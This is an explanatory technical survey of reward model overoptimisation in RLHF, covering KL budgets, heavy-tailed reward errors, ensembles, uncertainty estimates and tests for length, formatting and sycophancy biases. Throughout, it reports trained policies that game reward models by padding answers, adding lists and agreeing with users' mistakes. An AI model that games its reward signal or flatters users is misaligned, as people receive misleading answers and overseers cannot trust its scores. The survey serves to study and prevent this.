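The last column comes from the best-of-n formula. Halving the coefficient multiplied the divergence by five, taking it far beyond what a best-of-n sweep could reach, since even a sweep to n = 2,048 ends at 6.6 nats.

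Best-of-n can only select responses that the reference policy was reasonably likely to write. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the last update produced, so small changes add up. A slight preference for reassuring phrases can grow until they appear in every response, and the trained policy can end up writing text that the reference policy would not have produced in a billion attempts. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the reference policy grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

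A nat of divergence also has a different effect in best-of-n sampling than in reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward. People rated their summaries about equally, but the PPO policies were further from the reference policy. Some of the divergence in reinforcement learning changes the text without making it better or worse.

A KL limit from the sweep can therefore also be too strict. Suppose quality under reinforcement learning follows R = d(0.5 − 0.2 ln d). Quality then peaks at about 20 nats, with a gain of 0.90. A developer who carried over the 4-nat limit from the earlier invented case would stop at a gain of 0.72, about a fifth below the peak.

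The average proxy score carries over from the sweep to policy training better than the divergence does. Gao and colleagues found a fairly similar relation between proxy and gold scores for the two methods, though reinforcement learning showed a larger gap between the scores at first and then reached a higher peak gold score. If quality in a sweep stopped rising once the average proxy score had gone up by 1.5 points, a developer should have people judge the policy's responses before its average passes that level. A short trial run of policy training, judged in the same way, would test responses that the sweep can't reach.

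### Selecting for noise

The simplest explanation of why proxy scores overstate quality is that selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus random noise, both follow normal distributions, and the noise is independent of quality. Gao and colleagues prove that

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise),

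where V stands for variance and each gain is relative to the average response. If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. If the noise has half the standard deviation of quality, its variance is a quarter as large and the expected gain is 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4 points.

Under this formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Random noise of this kind can make quality rise less than the score, but it can't make quality fall, so the falls that Gao and colleagues observed need another cause. They attribute the falls mainly to responses outside the training data, where a feature such as length may no longer correlate with quality. The error is then no longer independent of quality, because the changes that raise the score also damage the response.

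### Heavy-tailed errors

A different danger arises when errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely in this case. The result depends on the tail of the distribution, which is how quickly very high scores become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of returns on financial assets, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential function.

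Suppose a policy differs from the reference policy only in scoring above some high threshold t more often, with probability 1/t. Because those scores all exceed t, they raise the average by at least about one point, however high t is. The table gives the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy for two invented reward models. The reference policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ under the first (a heavy tail) and e^(−t) under the second (a light tail).

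| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the light tail, the KL divergence is always close to one nat. With the heavy tail, it shrinks towards zero as t grows, so almost any penalty on it is too weak to prevent the change. In the last row, the policy generates 9,999 of every 10,000 responses as before, and the whole improvement in score comes from the remaining one. If that response scores highly only because of an error, true quality has not improved. The same method works with a larger multiple of 1/t, so the average score can rise without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

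A best-of-n sweep would not find this fault. In the last row, the reference policy produces such a response once in a trillion attempts.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty enough can raise true quality to any level. They tested two open reward models to see which case applies. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling 7B-alpha to score similar strings and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The score distributions looked light-tailed, although Starling's results on random strings were ambiguous.

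The team then used a search method designed for attacking language models to look for text that Starling would score very highly. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence. The average reward would rise by about 0.02, too little to outweigh a KL penalty. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse examples.

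These findings seem to contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who saw quality fall with reward models that were probably light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails in practice because policies that exploit the reward model's errors also pick up features people dislike. A light tail therefore prevents one kind of failure but not this more ordinary one.

Developers can plot the distribution of scores in the sweep's pool without collecting any labels, and a few scores far above the rest are worth checking. They can also cap the scores before training. Capping removes the heavy tail, but it also removes the extra reward for responses that really are exceptional. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an automated stock trader that would ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were capped.

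### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the KL budget K and the logarithm of the amount of data limits improvement. With plenty of data, a larger K brings more improvement. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further changes to the policy.

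The theory treats optimisation as picking the best item from a large collection. Each possible response has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. Under these assumptions no method can gain more than

s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of those are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM responses. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most s × √(2 ln N). The part with K comes from a standard inequality in information theory, which limits how much a policy can raise a normally distributed reward by moving K nats.

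If p is 1%, the most any method can gain with 10,000 comparisons is 3.3 standard deviations, and budgets beyond 5.3 nats are wasted. With 100,000 comparisons, the ceiling rises by about a fifth, to 3.9 standard deviations, and the useful budget rises to 7.6 nats.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-designed set of comparisons can come close to this upper bound. They compare every pair among √(2M) responses, so 10,000 comparisons rank about 141 responses. The logarithm of the number of responses is about half the logarithm in the upper bound, so for large datasets the upper bound is about √2 times the guaranteed gain. The same form holds when the labels contain random Bradley–Terry errors.

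In the experiments, the gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which the team arranged into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any n.

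For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in log M accounted for 99.0%, one in √M for 80.3% and a straight line in M for 57.1%. The results clearly show that returns to data diminish very fast. They are much weaker evidence for √log M over log M, because the two are nearly proportional over this range and each fit used only ten models. Statistical tests did favour √log M for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. With noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model, the fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

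The experiments also varied the number of comparisons by adding prompts. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may have come from more varied prompts. No people supplied labels, and no policy went through reinforcement learning. The team tested a second method, which reweights sampled responses as an ideal KL-penalised policy would, and found the same pattern. But reweighting, like best-of-n, can't produce responses that the reference policy didn't generate.

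The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A developer can't calculate the budget from the law, because nobody knows p for a real dataset, but can measure a starting point with a sweep and then adjust it. If quality peaks at 4 nats with 20,000 comparisons, doubling the data would justify adding between 0.35 and 0.7 nats, depending on whether the guarantee or the ceiling is the better guide. In best-of-n terms, n could rise from 147 to between about 210 and 300. A new sweep of the refitted reward model would show whether that holds.

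The law describes where improvement stops but does not predict how steeply quality falls afterwards. The proof assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and a larger budget would never reduce quality with such a proxy. Real reward models also make systematic errors, so a budget based on the law should be treated as an upper limit.

### Training without a separate reward model

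In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model to overoptimise. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

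The share of wins rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. Under loose constraints, the policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest models began to decline almost at once. IPO, whose loss is smallest at a fixed margin between the two responses, was less prone to this decline, and its largest model showed little or none. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

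The cause is that the comparisons don't determine how much probability the policy should give to responses nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference policy writes equally often. The data contain one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time minimises the loss, but so does one that gives A and B the same tiny probability and almost always writes C, which nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a small artificial task, where all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were missing from the data.

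With DPO, the fitted score and the policy are the same network, so a developer can't test the score before training the policy. The equivalent of a sweep is to save checkpoints throughout training, have people or an independent judge compare their responses, and keep the best checkpoint, which may come well before the end of the first pass through the data.

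## Ensembles and uncertainty estimates, from 2023

A best-of-n sweep needs people or an independent judge to show that a reward model's high scores are wrong. Developers can get a warning without new judgements by fitting several reward models, called an ensemble, to the same comparisons and checking how much their scores differ. The models should agree on a response if the data contain many similar ones, because they all had to fit the same labels. With few similar responses to learn from, they extrapolate differently, and a wide spread means that the score is partly a guess.

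Reward models can have similar held-out accuracy despite these differences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fitted 25 reward models with 3 billion parameters each to the Reddit summarisation data. Their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they had started from the same pretrained model, and 40% of the time if they had not.

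### Scarce data and divided opinion

A reward model can be unsure because it has seen too few similar comparisons, or because people themselves are divided. More labels help only with scarce data. Suppose three members predict the chance that people prefer response A to response B:

| Situation | Members' predictions | Average | Variance between members | Average variance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
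| Many similar pairs, and raters split evenly | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Few similar pairs | 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The last column averages p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The two variances add up to 0.25 in both rows, so the average prediction alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but the variance between members can. In the first row, the members agree that both responses are equally likely to be preferred, and a developer has to decide whose taste should count. In the second row, the members disagree, and a few dozen labels on similar pairs could resolve the disagreement.

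*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement among ensemble members and disagreement among annotators as separate measures of uncertainty, and gives the reward less weight when either is high. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used simple decision problems and simulated control tasks, not language models.

### Combining the scores

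Policy training needs one number per response, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the members' scores. In this invented example, the rule decides which response wins:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 3, 2.5, 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The mean score ranks A above B. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank B higher, because one member gives A a low score. Both are forms of pessimistic scoring, which lowers the reward where members disagree. This avoids a mistake if the other two members overrate A because of its padding, but it rejects the better response if the low score is wrong. With a variance penalty weight below 0.27, A would still rank first.

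Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

combined score = −β × ln(average of e^(−score/β))

A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. In between, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β at 1, it gives 2.0 for A and 2.4 for B, matching the last column. With β at 0.1, the exact formula gives A a score of 1.1, but the variance version gives −7, far below any member's score. The team suggests setting β to the KL penalty coefficient, but says the two need not be equal. It also calculates that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%, which is too noisy to justify tuning the penalty precisely.

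Members' scores must also share a scale before taking their minimum or variance. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when a member adds a constant to all its scores on a prompt, so each member can have a different offset. If member 3 scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum is always member 3's score and the ensemble has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced their score-centring loss term to prevent this. *RewardUQ* calls the step crucial and often overlooked. Halving every score also quarters the variance, so the weight on a variance penalty must double to keep the same ranking.

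### Evidence that ensembles help

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules with a gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the team reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the comparisons.

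In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models achieved a final gold score about 30% higher than the average single model with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy labels. There was no overoptimisation when the ensemble used the minimum of its members' scores or penalised their variance, but using the mean score did lead to overoptimisation when labels were noisy.

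Under PPO, pessimistic scoring without a KL penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

Pessimism improved results more under PPO than in best-of-n. With 1.3-billion-parameter members and noisy labels, best-of-n responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single reward models 72.3% of the time, and the variance penalty raised this only to 73.8%. Under PPO, the penalty raised the win rate from 56.2% to 63.1%. When PPO trained on the mean with noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5 times, whereas under the variance penalty it grew by about 20%. This suggests that the penalty helped more under PPO because the policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses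 on which the members disagreed.

Ensembles of four or five members did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Small differences in validation loss did not predict which single models would overoptimise, and the member with the highest loss was among those that did not. This weakens the hope, raised by Gao and colleagues' results, that held-out loss could be an early guide to robustness, at least among models of the same size fitted to the same data.

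The experiment favoured ensembles in one respect. It reversed labels at random, which does not consistently reward any feature, so these errors were unlikely to lead the members to the same mistake. Members are more likely to share a mistake when human raters like long answers, because their labels consistently reward length.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. For the third, summarizing news, they used a reward for factual consistency. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds. They could then build ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs or from the same one.

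Changing only the fine-tuning seed makes an ensemble's members differ little, because they start with the same internal features from pretraining and learn to weight them from the same comparisons. Changing the pretraining seed gives each member different initial weights and a different sample of text to learn from, so the members can represent the same response differently, which matters when the response is unfamiliar.

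In a test of overrating, one 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and others scored its choice. The selecting model gave its choices an average score of 2.88, while models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63 and models from other runs gave them 2.35. An ensemble built on one pretrained model would therefore have missed about half of the overrating that the wider group exposed.

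The next table gives the share of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the reference policy, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

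Here the plain mean did better than the minimum, unlike in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label tests. More conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summaries.

Reinforcement learning widened the differences. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025 reduced the larger model's average score for the trained policy from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with five fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.51 to 1.22 with five pretraining seeds, the most varied ensemble. The larger model was trained on the same preference data and may have scored the policies too high, since evaluation by a separate language model showed more reward hacking.

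The failures were easy to see in the text. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, but about half of the policy's responses after training on the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. The ensemble members' scores did not diverge on these outputs, because all the members had extrapolated in the same direction.

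Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding general result. As an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its mean reward approaches the policy that the members' long-run average reward would produce. This limiting policy is the best one under the true reward if the members' errors cancel on average, but if the members share a bias, a bigger ensemble only reproduces that bias more exactly.

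Shared errors also limit the value of extra members. If J members have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean's error, as a fraction of one member's, is

1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J.

With ρ at 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of a single member's, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that a panel of four existing reward models was worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

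### Testing the uncertainty estimates

Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times. Even five fine-tuned models multiply the compute needed for every score during policy training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes this compute as prohibitive for large models and proposes a single reward model that predicts several quantiles of the reward. The median is the score, and the width of the interval around it is the uncertainty estimate.

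*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four other designs, each built on one pretrained model:

- 20 small scoring networks on top of a frozen language model
- eight adapters, each of which adjusts the whole language model slightly
- one policy trained with DPO, which scores each response 20 times with different features randomly switched off
- one linear scoring head, with a formula that widens the uncertainty for features that rarely varied within the training pairs

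Each design gives a score and a margin around it. Suppose response A scores 2.0 ± 0.5 and B scores 0.8 ± 0.4. The lowest plausible gap is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 and the highest is 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1, so the chance that people prefer A lies between 57% and 89%. A prediction counts as confident under the framework when the two score ranges don't overlap, as in this example.

To measure the accuracy of these bounds, the team counted how many correct and incorrect predictions were confident. It combined the counts into a ranking score:

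CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, 500 of them confidently, and 200 wrong, 50 of them confidently, scores 0.46. A model with the same accuracy that was confident in every prediction would score 0.40.

The calibration measure extends expected calibration error to the bounds. It groups pairs by their lower bound and counts an error only when people chose the response less often than the group's average lower bound. If that average is 57% and people chose the response 70% of the time, the error is zero. Very wide bounds would also give zero error, so a developer also needs the count of confident predictions.

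The team trained these designs on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the small networks on one dataset. The language model's size and initialization mattered more than the choice of design. Designs that kept the language model frozen did much better with a model already trained on preferences, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, than with a general-purpose one. Increasing the model's size brought diminishing returns, because confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose.

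Part of the better starting point's advantage presumably comes from the 26 million preference pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. The recommendation to start from such a model is also in tension with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensemble members need different pretraining, though the two results concern different risks. *RewardUQ* tested bounds on a fixed benchmark without training a policy, so it did not measure whether the members would share errors on responses found through optimisation.

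### Disagreement as a check before training

A developer can score the responses from a best-of-n sweep with an ensemble and measure how much the score gap between two responses to the same prompt varies across members. Using gaps rather than raw scores cancels each member's arbitrary constant. If the gaps vary much more among the selected responses than among held-out comparisons, best-of-n is already selecting text that the preference data do not cover.

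People can inspect the prompts with the widest spread and then label them again. The evidence for choosing labels this way is weak. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that labels chosen by ensemble disagreement improved language reward models no more than randomly chosen ones, a negative result that both Eisenstein and colleagues and Afrin and Shihab cite. Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because they had started from the same pretrained model. Spending part of the labelling budget on random prompts would be prudent, since this also reveals errors on which the members agree.

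The training system can also refuse to score a response when the spread passes a limit, and either send it to a stronger judge or leave it out of the update. Replacing the score with 0 would be a mistake if 0 is above average for that prompt. Before relying on such a limit, a developer should check that it separates reliable scores from unreliable ones. Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of 1,000 held-out pairs. If removing the 200 pairs with the widest spread raises accuracy on the rest to 74%, the model was right on only 54% of the removed pairs, so a wide spread does indicate less reliable scores. If accuracy stays at 70%, refusing to score those pairs doesn't help.

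Agreement among the members is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Suppose all three give a padded response a score of 3. Its true quality might be 3, or it might be 1, with every member overrating it by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them alone can distinguish the two, as Afrin and Shihab prove. Detecting such an error requires a human judgement, a program that checks the answer, or a direct test of how padding changes the score.

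## Finding features the score rewards by mistake, from 2023

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict the recorded choices, including features that raters never meant to reward. Suppose raters want informative responses, which are usually longer in the data. A network can detect length far more easily than informativeness, so it can lower its loss early in training by scoring longer responses higher. If the longer response wins 60% of comparisons and the network has learned only length, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the longer response always scores ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 points more, which a policy can then gain by padding its responses.

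More comparisons of the same kind may not help. If length and information always rise together in the data, a score that tracks either one fits the labels equally well. Only a long, empty response or a short, informative one can show which one the score tracks. Policy training pushes towards long, empty responses.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from length. They fitted reward models to three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD pairs replies that a language model wrote when instructed to be helpful or unhelpful. They then trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO and grouped the responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide. Any rise in the average score within a bin must come from something other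 than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

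On WebGPT, the score rose almost entirely because more responses fell into the bins for longer responses. For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length / target − 1|, which ignores content. With a target of 156 tokens, a 156-token response scores 1 and a 78-token response scores 0.5. Policies trained on this formula won about as often as those trained on the learned scores.

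Language models imitating human raters judged these wins. They may favour long answers too, but that can't fully explain the results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight WebGPT samples, the responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained policy's responses averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers.

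The imbalance in the data was modest, yet across eight responses to the same prompt, score correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. To find out why, the team tracked each training pair through several passes over the data. Most pairs never produced a clear score gap. When the model was confident, it usually scored the longer response higher, both when it was right and when it was wrong. It had apparently learned to favor length from a small set of easy pairs and learned little from the rest.

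The team also removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, though the smaller dataset may explain part of the drop. On Stack, the correlation with length disappeared, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers that beat the standard PPO policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

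Developers have since tried to remove the preference for longer answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct one. The padded versions averaged 477 words and the other answers fewer than 190. A reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with or without padding. An older model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did worse, so a wrong answer could win because it was shorter. The team links this reversal to training data curated to remove the preference for length.

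### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or go along with their mistakes, drew wide attention in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already looked for its source in preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from those features.

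The regression predicted the preferred response in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though the data also rewarded truthfulness. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score increase of only 0.24, but a policy could gain that increase whenever a user expresses an opinion.

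The team then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the effect of agreement, because the responses also differed in detail and polish. The bare corrections gave no details, whereas the team had used another reward model to choose each endorsement from 4,096 samples. Corrections that explained the error make a fairer comparison, but the result was still poor. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

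Best-of-n sampling against this reward model, with n up to 32, reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing answers to suit the user and repeating the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning against the same reward model, however, flattering feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training had probably contributed too.

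*Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) measured sycophancy at successive checkpoints of the SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu models. It attributes most of the behaviour to the earlier stages of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and gives preference training a secondary role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets and found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

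A blanket penalty on agreement would therefore penalise many correct responses. The reward model is still worth testing for sycophancy, wherever the behaviour began, because training with a score that strongly penalises sycophancy should remove some of it.

### Matched pairs

A matched-pair test measures the effect of one feature directly. The tester copies each response, changes only that feature in the copy, and scores both versions with the exported reward model. The tester then calculates the share of pairs in which the copy scores higher and the average change in score across all pairs.

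Suppose a tester ends each of 200 responses with an extra paragraph of about 50 words that repeats the answer. The padded copy scores higher than the original in 150 pairs, or 75%. If padding had no effect, the share would fall between 43% and 57% in 95 of 100 such tests. The average score change is +0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.6 / √200 ≈ 0.08. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.40 predicts that people choose the padded copy about 60% of the time.

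Whether that is a mistake depends on what people want, so raters should judge the same pairs. If they choose the padded copy 45% of the time, their preference implies a score gap of ln(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ −0.20, and the reward model overvalues the paragraph by 0.60 points. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points on the 45%, the model overvalues it by roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points.

The average can also hide a difference between good and bad responses. If padding adds 0.1 points to the 100 best originals and 0.7 to the 100 worst, the average is still 0.40, but padding narrows the score gap between weak and strong responses. The tester should therefore split the results by quality as well as by topic.

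*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a test of this kind. GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one containing the keyword "AI" and one without it. The base reward model scored the keyword version higher 76.9% of the time, with average scores of 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it. Four other reward models tended to score the version without the keyword higher.

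### Changing only one thing

A program can remove bold text or exclamation marks without changing any other character. Adding a fixed phrase also works well. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. Hedging a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the unhedged one, the more misleading of the two.

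Testing features such as tone or depth requires a language model to rewrite the text, and the rewriter may also fix typos, simplify sentences or drop a fact. *RATE* (2024) proposes rewriting twice to correct for these extra changes. Suppose a short response scores 3.0. A rewriter lengthens it, and the score rises to 3.6. The rewriter then shortens the long version, and the score falls to 3.3. Comparing the long version with the original gives length an effect of 0.6 points, but 0.3 of that came from the rewriter's tidying. Comparing the two rewritten texts gives an effect of 0.3. This correction works only if the rewriter makes similar unintended changes in both directions.

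To test whether a reward model favors agreement with the user, a tester can keep the responses fixed and change the opinion stated in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues varied the user's opinion when testing chatbots, adding a line such as "I really like the poem" to a request for feedback. A reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts, so the tester has to compare the gap between the two responses' scores under each prompt. Suppose praise for a poem scores 0.6 points higher than criticism when the user likes the poem, and 0.4 points lower when the user dislikes it. The poem and both responses are the same, so the change in the user's opinion moved the gap by a full point.

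### Rewording and restyling

Public benchmarks have applied these ideas on a larger scale. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the comparisons in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes were mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitated everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. A third group was specific to particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a program.

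The clearest result came from the mathematics problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading marked "Answer". Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its apparent skill at mathematics came from recognizing the box. All ten reward models in the study lost accuracy under the various changes, sometimes falling below chance. The most accurate of the seven conventional models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

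A few of the changes are debatable. One adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the incorrect one. The comments don't affect how either program runs, but a reader might reasonably dislike correct code labeled "bad". A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the team checked only a small number by hand.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores by adding the squared difference between the scores to the loss. On difficult chat comparisons, altering the text then reduced accuracy by an average of 8.7 points, down from 16.6. The training also helped with kinds of changes it had not included. However, accuracy on the unaltered comparisons dropped by 1.7 to 5.7 points, depending on the subject.

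*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models prefer correct responses to incorrect ones when the style of each varies. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote both a correct and an incorrect response. It then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. In three of them the styles match, in three the correct response has the richer style, and in three the incorrect one does.

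| Reward model | Correct response is richer | Same style | Incorrect response is richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average of nearly 40 reward models, but when the incorrect response had the richer style, its accuracy fell below chance, to 28.4% for mathematics and 30.7% for code. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does best when the correct response is plainer. A tester who looked only at the last column would think SOLAR was the most reliable of the three, so testers need all three columns to see whether style matters and in which direction.

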